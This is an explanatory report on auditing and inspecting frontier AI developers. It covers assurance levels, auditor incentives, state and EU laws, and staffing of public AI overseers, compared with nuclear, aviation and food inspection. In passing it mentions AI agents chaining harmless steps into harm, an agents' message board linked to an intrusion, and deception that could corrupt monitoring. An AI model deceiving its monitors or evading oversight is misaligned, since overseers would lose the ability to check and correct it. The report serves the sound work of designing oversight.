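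The United States added an overseer of auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, which gave Andersen good reason to keep Enron happy. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects a selection of audits, and can fine or bar firms that do them badly.

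The inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. They deliberately pick risky audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so this does not mean that 39% of company accounts are false. It does show that trained and legally liable professionals often do less than their own standards require.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not directly asked a Singapore bank for years about money the company said it held there.

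### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues would welcome AI companies publishing more so that everyone could check them, but they don't think this can replace audits. Some details should stay secret because they would help people steal a model or get around its safeguards. Companies use some models only internally, where no outsider can test them. Companies also choose what to publish, so readers of a safety report may not learn exactly how the company ran a test or whether it left out a bad result.

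Outsiders test leading models before release, but largely on the companies' terms. Most get only the same access as an ordinary customer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models, reported from outside testers. That control gives readers less reason to trust the published findings. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, describes developers deciding when and how deeply to involve assessors.

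An accurate test of a single model can also mislead. A company may control its public chatbot well but not a version built for one customer. It may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the test. An AI agent can combine many harmless-looking steps into something harmful. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" and want auditors to avoid them by examining the whole company, including its computing hardware.

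The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues leave out slower changes to society, citing the gradual loss of human skills as an example. A company could therefore pass every check while its customers forget how to do the work they have handed over to AI. If that loss matters, someone other than these auditors has to monitor it.

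### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of one system, some internal documents | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities or obvious safety failures | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
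| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Whether the company followed its own policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years without a break; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Whether the company is hiding a major training run or cutting corners | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
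| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Whether the company is complying even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are rough guesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

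An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, as EY seems to have done with Wirecard's claims about its money in Singapore. A three-week test of one OpenAI model would probably not have revealed the agents' message board, which some staff had seen before the Hugging Face intrusion. An AAL-2 auditor, who reads incident records and interviews people in several departments, would have had a fair chance of hearing about it.

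In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already possible and expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure of both dates.

The two higher levels are hard because the auditor has to establish that nothing is missing. An employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can switch off a safety feature in seconds. Proposed remedies include paying whistleblowers and compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were doing so that a secret training run would show up as unexplained use. Cryptography may also let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. In one pilot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried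 software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

The public is also meant to use the levels to judge how far to trust a result. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud and auditors promise much less. People who hear that an AI company "passed its audit" may not ask at which level, so a cheap AAL-1 audit could earn a company nearly as much trust as a much more thorough one.

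### A few hundred people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations that specialise in assessing the safety of frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time employees between them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, has about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff. These figures date from around the end of 2025 and count everyone in the field, so the number who could lead an audit of a whole company is smaller.

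Whether that is enough depends on what they have to audit. Suppose there are 12 leading developers and an auditor costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would pay for a little over three person-years of work, so auditing all 12 developers annually would occupy about 40 people. At AAL-3, if each audit cost $5 million a year, the same companies would need about 200 people, which could be most of the field. Even on demanding assumptions, supervising AI developers therefore takes dozens or hundreds of specialists.

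That total leaves out organisations that deploy AI. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on developers because one improvement to a model benefits everybody who builds on it. They accept that hospitals and benefits agencies need their own checks, and think an audit of a deployer can't be fully credible unless somebody has audited the underlying model.

A shortage of auditors can also weaken the law. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to get independent outside evaluations, but they may be excused if they can't find qualified assessors.

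To increase the supply of auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate and extra qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole audit. Academics could also train to take part in audits. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

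Brundage and colleagues also worry about lawsuits. An audit firm is tiny compared with the companies it examines, and one claim over a critical report could ruin it, so auditors may turn down the riskiest systems. They want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. This differs somewhat from accounting, where the threat of being sued is one reason to believe an auditor's opinion. They would limit the protection so that it never leaves both the developer and the auditor free of liability for the same harm.

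### From proposal to law

Companies have taken small steps towards audits of this kind. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR saw an unredacted version of the evidence and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. *The Launch of AVERI* announced plans for pilot audits by AVERI, a research institute that Brundage co-founded to promote auditing. Completed audits that go deeper than METR's review are hard to find.

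In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must annually hire an auditor with technical expertise in the safety of such models.

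According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Illinois audit tests compliance only with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises less may pass more easily. The company redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues want regulators to receive the full report in some cases.

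The fine for a first violation, such as failing to get the audit, is at most $1 million, which is about what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit costs. The fine for each repeat violation is up to $3 million. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could soon be outdated, because developers increasingly improve models in ways other than using more computing power in the initial training. Brundage and colleagues therefore want any legal threshold to be easy to change.

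A California law signed in September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing that recognition, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. Developers do not have to use these auditors. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a company's having been audited to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

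A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

Illinois therefore requires audits but has no official body to vouch for the auditors, while California will vouch for auditors but leaves audits optional. The PCAOB model needs both mandatory audits and official oversight of auditors. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would provide both by requiring large developers to hire auditing organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea.

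The most recent international promise is weaker than either state's law. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Under existing practices, the company picks the tester and negotiates the terms, so a signatory could keep this promise without changing anything.

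Another passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with credible third-party evaluation. This commitment would mean more, but only once the authorities have such standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

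### Who pays the auditor

Both state laws keep the traditional arrangement in which companies pay their own auditors. Developers in Illinois will hire theirs. California lets a recognised organisation take money from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

Brundage and colleagues think that condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still go easy on a client to win next year's contract or get access to the next model. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or an industry levy could pay auditors instead. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

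Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to move about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new auditing system. The rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

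Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

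The experiment changed the auditors' incentives but not their training. A society could therefore train many expert overseers and still learn very little from them if they depend on the companies they examine.

It is less clear how well the remedy would work for AI. The experiment tested the changes together, so it didn't measure how much each one contributed. A second engineer can check an audit by measuring the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Someone with the same access could likewise repeat an AI auditor's tests of a model, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that an overseer of auditors should do this. Judgments about whether a company's managers take safety seriously are harder to check, because two honest auditors might disagree. Random assignment is also harder when there are few audit organisations and each has its own speciality.

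Repeat checks also work better when the auditor has less to gain from pleasing the client. Suppose a favourable report brings an auditor future work worth $1 million, and the overseer repeats one audit in ten and always spots a false report. Lying pays on average unless the penalty is more than $10 million ($1 million ÷ 0.1), which a small non-profit may be unable to pay. The overseer could repeat half the audits, which would lower the necessary penalty to $2 million, or it could assign auditors itself so that a favourable report doesn't bring them future work.

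Accountants also limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for leading AI companies would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%. There may be too few of these companies to support more than one or two such auditors, so Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other work.

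### Bias audits in New York City

New York City already requires audits of some AI tools, but it makes the employers that use them responsible rather than the companies that develop them. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools used to screen applicants or employees. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

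The audit's central calculation is a simple comparison of selection rates. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups. The law does not set a minimum ratio or require employers to act on a low one. The audit does not have to examine age or disability, or whether the tool selects people who do the job well.

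Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study led by Lucas Wright, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers that published neither had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

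The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mostly on complaints, which were a poor way to find violations because job applicants can seldom tell that software rejected them. It had received only two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

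New York's experience shows how an audit can become a formality. An auditor can calculate every ratio correctly, and the employer can publish them all, without anybody deciding whether the tool is fair. Brundage and colleagues fear the same outcome for audits of AI developers. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who must meet a numerical target tend to work on the number instead of what it was supposed to measure.

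Their remedy is to set the goals of an audit but leave the methods open. The auditor would choose the tests, widen the inquiry if something looked wrong, and try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Companies would not see the test questions in advance or train their models on them. But this freedom makes audits harder to compare, and a company could shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposed overseer would have to prevent that, partly by checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and would need to be more active than New York's to succeed.

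### When an audit goes out of date

An AI company can change its product the day after an auditor leaves, so an audit of it can go out of date in a way that an audit of last year's accounts does not. Brundage and colleagues say that some conclusions may become misleading "within days or weeks", yet Illinois and New York City both use a yearly audit cycle. A company that releases a model every three months would release about four between Illinois audits.

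One proposal would set how often each thing is checked by how quickly it can change. Auditors would review slow-moving things, such as how managers make safety decisions, once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new model or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor whatever can change overnight, such as filters and the model's behaviour. Every audit would list the conditions its conclusions depend on, including the model version and its safety settings. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level.

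No agreed definition of a material change exists yet. If every small update cancels the certificate, companies will either stop fixing minor faults or ignore the system. If only major releases count, a company can change a model a great deal through small updates. Outsiders can do part of the monitoring with existing tools that query a model through its public interface and detect changes in its behaviour. They can't do this for models that a company uses only internally, so the auditor needs a permanent connection to the company's systems or staff in its offices. US bank supervisors and nuclear safety inspectors already work inside the largest banks and the power plants they oversee, but they have government authority to be there.

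## Government regulators and inspectors

Federal rules require every US nuclear plant operator to give government inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access" to the site. No private auditor can demand either. With such powers, a small group of officials may be able to supervise a whole industry, but how small the group can be depends on what it has to inspect.

Regulators limit the number of inspectors they need in different ways. Some station a few inspectors permanently on site, some send inspectors to check what an operator has declared, and some leave most of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. The table gives rounded figures for recent years, except for the Boeing row, which describes the period before the two 737 MAX crashes.

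| Where | Inspectors | What they inspect |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | At least two per site, so more than 100 | 94 reactors at 54 sites |
| US meat and poultry plants | About 7,800 | About 6,800 plants, which handle some 160 million livestock and nearly 10 billion birds a year |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Fewer than 300 | More than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations around the world |
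| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at Boeing | A little over 40 officials, and about 1,500 Boeing employees acting for them | The aircraft of one manufacturer |

### Inspectors on site

Two resident inspectors can watch over a nuclear plant because it stays in one place and changes slowly. Reactors run for decades, and the operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a significant change. The inspectors walk round the plant, watch safety tests and read the operator's records of faults. When they need a metallurgist or an earthquake expert, they can call on the rest of the NRC, which employed about 2,800 people in 2024. The NRC moves resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the operator.

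Inspectors can miss serious damage even in a plant where they work every day. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the hole grew. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had suspected cracks in the lid and wanted the plant to shut down for a check by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision.

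AI development is concentrated enough that a government could station ten inspectors at each of 12 leading developers for the price of 120 salaries. But a developer may change its models and safeguards every week without outside approval, and most of what inspectors would examine is code and rented data centres. They would need access to the developer's computer systems more than office space, and would need to know which of the week's changes mattered.

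Meat plants have more inspectors than nuclear plants because US law forbids a slaughterhouse to operate unless a government inspector is there to examine every carcass. Of these regulators, meat inspectors come closest to checking every output. US plants process 10 billion birds a year, or about 38 million on each of 260 working days, nearly four times the number of AI drafts in the imagined country. Fewer than 8,000 inspectors can manage this because they look at each bird so briefly. On a fast line, one inspector watches 140 birds a minute. If each bird took ten minutes, as a benefit claim does, the United States would need about a million inspectors for poultry alone.

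Inspectors can't detect salmonella with a quick look, so since the late 1990s the government has also made plants control their own hazards and has tested meat samples in laboratories. Most faults in AI drafts would also escape a quick look. A refusal letter with the wrong income reads just as well as one with the right income, so officials who only glanced at each letter would achieve very little.

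### Checking what a country has declared

The IAEA tries to make sure that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors then visit, measure some of it, and leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind so that they needn't measure the same container again next time. The central calculation is

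MUF = PB + X − Y − PE,

where MUF is "material unaccounted for", PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock the inspectors measure at the end. A store that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg should hold 520 kg. If the inspectors measure 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it can tolerate small discrepancies.

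Fewer than 300 inspectors can cover most of the world this way because the dangerous material is rare, hard to make and easy to measure. Measurement becomes a problem at very large plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so the agency has to rely more on continuous monitoring.

Computing power is the nearest thing AI has to plutonium. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Illinois's audit law, would take nearly 8,000 years on one chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 of these chips, and a company can't easily hide that many or the electricity they use. Inspectors could count the chips and then look for undeclared work using compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors.

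The accounting has the same problem with scale. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip working for one day). If a company has a million such chips, a 1% error over a year is 3.65 million chip-days, which could hide a whole training run.

Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous whoever made it, but two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in capability and behavior. Inspectors could use a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's files as a seal, because changing even one number in the model changes the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint would show that the model in use is the one that was tested, but not that the test was adequate.

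A system based on declarations can also miss undeclared activity. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order, while Iraq worked on a weapon in other buildings on the site and elsewhere. The agency's member states responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. AI inspectors would need a similar right to examine models and data centres that a company has not declared. Swabs cannot detect a copied model, so AI inspectors would depend more on tips from staff.

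### Letting the manufacturer check itself

Boeing's engineers know more about Boeing's aircraft than anyone at the FAA, and the law allows some of them to approve designs on the agency's behalf while staying on Boeing's payroll. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's Boeing office had about one official for every 35 of these employees, and the agency had delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX to the company.

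The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In 2016, late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. Different FAA offices knew different things about it, and key officials never fully understood it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

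People at Boeing knew what the software could do, so more expertise there would not have fixed this. The problem was that they worked for the company whose product they were judging. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say over who gets these jobs and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the work. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the head of the FAA told senators that the agency had relied too much on checking paperwork, and the FAA moved more inspectors into the factories.

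Regulators depend on AI developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. Boeing needed a certificate before it could sell the aircraft, but no one needs one to release a general-purpose AI model in the United States, Britain or the EU. AI developers also write their own safety frameworks and run most of the tests, and their employees have no legal duty to a regulator when they do this work. Appointing some of these employees to act for the state, and protecting them from their managers, would be an improvement, but the officials supervising them would still need to know enough to notice a late change like the one to MCAS.

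### When officials should test models themselves

A regulator with limited staff has to decide which examinations to do itself and which to leave to private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) derived a three-step procedure for making this decision from nine auditing regimes, including aviation, medical devices, company accounts and radio equipment.

The regulator first asks how critical the examination is. It is critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the auditor will see information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A critical examination calls for independence, so officials should do it themselves or appoint someone who doesn't owe the job to the company. The regulator then asks who has, or could quickly acquire, the staff, skill and access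 to do the work. If there are very many examinations and none involves sensitive information, private firms will be more efficient. Finally, the regulator chooses the kind of auditor that has the qualities the examination needs.

In the simplest case, radio equipment, private bodies test the devices and officials check those bodies. Regulators use this arrangement because there are far too many devices for officials to test each one, the tests are standard, and a faulty device does limited harm.

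For AI, Stein and colleagues would have officials run the most sensitive tests of a model, such as having weapons experts try to misuse it, especially when the tester needs to see the model's inner workings. Mistakes in these tests would be the most dangerous. Private auditors like those Brundage and colleagues describe could review a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access. Officials would accredit these auditors and check their work.

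The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is thinner than the word "procedure" suggests. Stein and colleagues describe who does the checking in each industry but do not measure whether it works. They class aviation as a regime with heavy public involvement at every stage, yet at Boeing much of that involvement consisted of officials relying on the company. They are also unsure where AI belongs. On their scale of how demanding an industry is, which runs from 1 to 3, accounting averages 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. They place advanced AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86.

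One estimate is that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. One method used for the estimate compares staff with revenue. By its count, about 1,800 FAA staff do comparable work for an industry with revenue of $63 billion, or 29 for every billion dollars. At that ratio, the American generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024, would need about 720 people. The same calculation with medical devices gives about 160.

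Scaling by industry revenue from nuclear cybersecurity gives an estimate of about 1,700 staff for AI, although the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has only around 40 people working on nuclear cybersecurity. Revenue is therefore a poor basis for the estimate, as Stein and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the AI industry's revenue quadrupled, so would the estimate, even if the same dozen companies released the same number of models.

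Their other method, which estimates staffing from the work required, makes more sense. For one new model, they think four jobs might each take 10 to 100 people for a month: having experts try to misuse it, drawing out hidden abilities with extra tools, studying how people use it, and assessing its effects on society. Judging the evidence and managing the project would take 5 to 25 more, for a total of 45 to 425 person-months. If 12 developers each released four models a year, examining them all would take roughly 180 to 1,700 people. That range is exaggerated because it adds up all the lowest estimates and all the highest ones, and officials wouldn't need to repeat everything for a minor release, so a few hundred people seems about right.

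The mix of staff also matters. Stein and colleagues reproduce figures by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo on the balance between lawyers and people who monitor companies at American agencies. At the FAA, the NRC and the meat inspectorate, monitors make up more than 90% of the two groups combined. At the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers mainly by suing companies, they make up 3%. An agency staffed mainly by lawyers can punish an AI company after something has gone wrong, but will rarely find the fault itself.

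### The EU's AI Office

Of the three main public AI overseers, only the EU's AI Office can force a developer to cooperate. Published counts of its staff range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things.

The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply to the European Parliament reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The total includes people who promote AI research and innovation. Two units do most of the enforcement, one working on regulation and compliance and the other on how the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks. Together they have 71 staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The lowest count is 36, from Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts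 Sunday with a 36-person team*, and it covers only the unit that evaluates models. This seems to be the safety unit, which would leave about 35 people in the other. The difference between 36 and "over 40" may reflect different dates or ways of counting.

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. These are probably the same posts as the 40 or so that Politis says will become available across the two units during 2027, so adding the two figures would count them twice. An earlier plan for 53 more staff, reported by Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, may also include some of them. If the Commission fills the 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027.

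Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). When the office had about 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on the Act, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 people to implement the rules. Both figures are within the range that Stein and colleagues' work suggests.

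The office has missed such targets before. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In September 2025 it still had just over 125.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require access to them. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can take its model off the EU market. These powers partly make up for the office's shortage of people. Its team of 36 can't test every model thoroughly, but it can make companies run tests, hand over the results and answer questions about them. The team then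 needs enough skill to recognize an evasive answer, but this takes far fewer people than running all the tests itself.

The European Commission has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists for two-year terms, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the office and national authorities on which models pose large-scale risks and how to evaluate them. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may prompt an investigation. Its members have other jobs, so the panel is more a source of advice than of extra inspectors.

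### Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute has more technical specialists than the EU's safety unit has staff, but it cannot compel companies to do anything. It employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Its parent ministry, DSIT, has since reported that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Companies give it access before release voluntarily, and making this mandatory would require legislation.

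Developers' goodwill has already failed once to secure the institute's access to new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, which is long enough to miss a launch in an industry that releases models every few weeks. Its expertise could not prevent the delay, because the companies are mostly American and had no legal duty to Britain.

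The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies take part voluntarily here too. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's (Burke, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The $10 million would pay for 33 specialists at $300,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

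Policymakers in Washington broadly agree that this is too little, but not on how much would be enough. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre's existing tasks would cost up to $84 million.

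Money alone might not be enough, since no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. The centre has also lost some of its independence. Its director left within days of being hired in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and it still had no permanent head in November. By August it had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential appointees.

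Burke reports that critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. But while the reports stay secret, they give people outside the government little reassurance, however good the testers are.

### Pay, passports and slow hiring

Governments pay much less than AI companies for the same skills. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) found that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading companies could easily earn more than $1 million. At the time, the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser job had closed the previous December. By the summer of 2026, it had appointed the Oxford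 professor Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser.

Low pay can't be the whole explanation, because the British institute also pays less than private companies but has attracted senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers more than normal civil service salaries, avoids much of the usual bureaucracy, and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. The AI Office hires only EU citizens, tries to balance 27 nationalities, and takes months to make each appointment, and some candidates accept other offers while they wait. At least two of its staff moved to the British institute in 2025. The American centre also requires its employees to be US citizens, according to its parent agency, NIST.

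Some of these obstacles are much cheaper to remove than the gap in pay. The EU could shorten its hiring process or hire foreign specialists without spending more on salaries. The citizenship rule is defensible because these officials see secrets that other governments would like to steal, but security checks on individuals might serve the same purpose.

A few hundred well-paid officials would also be cheap by the standards of public spending. Paying 300 specialists $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, less than the NRC spends on nuclear safety. The NRC recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, and Stein and colleagues suggest partly funding AI overseers the same way. The state would set and collect the fees, so an inspector would have no reason to please any particular company.

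### From a dozen developers to thousands of deployers

All of these bodies mainly supervise the companies that make the models. Supervising the hospitals, banks and welfare offices that use AI is a different task because there are so many of them. The AI Act leaves most of these deployers to national authorities rather than to Brussels. AI Founders nevertheless describes 36 officials as the entire European control team, and it predicts that enforcement will mostly follow complaints.

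The national authorities are currently the weaker part of the design. The Act gave member states until August 2025 to name them, and many missed the deadline. An undated open letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works warned that authorities without powers and resources can't carry out their legal duties. The EU's decision to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems gives governments until December 2027 to hire and train inspectors, but it also gives them an excuse to delay doing so.

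Inspecting deployers takes more people than inspecting developers, but is perhaps still feasible. An inspector could spend two weeks at each organisation, long enough to ask how the staff check the system and to read the 299 cases that would probably reveal a fault affecting 1% of drafts. Allowing for travel and reports, the inspector might visit 20 organisations a year. At that rate, the imagined country would need 50 inspectors to visit all 1,000 of its uses annually. A country with 100,000 organisations that use AI for important decisions could visit each of them every five years with 1,000 inspectors, about an eighth of the number who inspect American meat.

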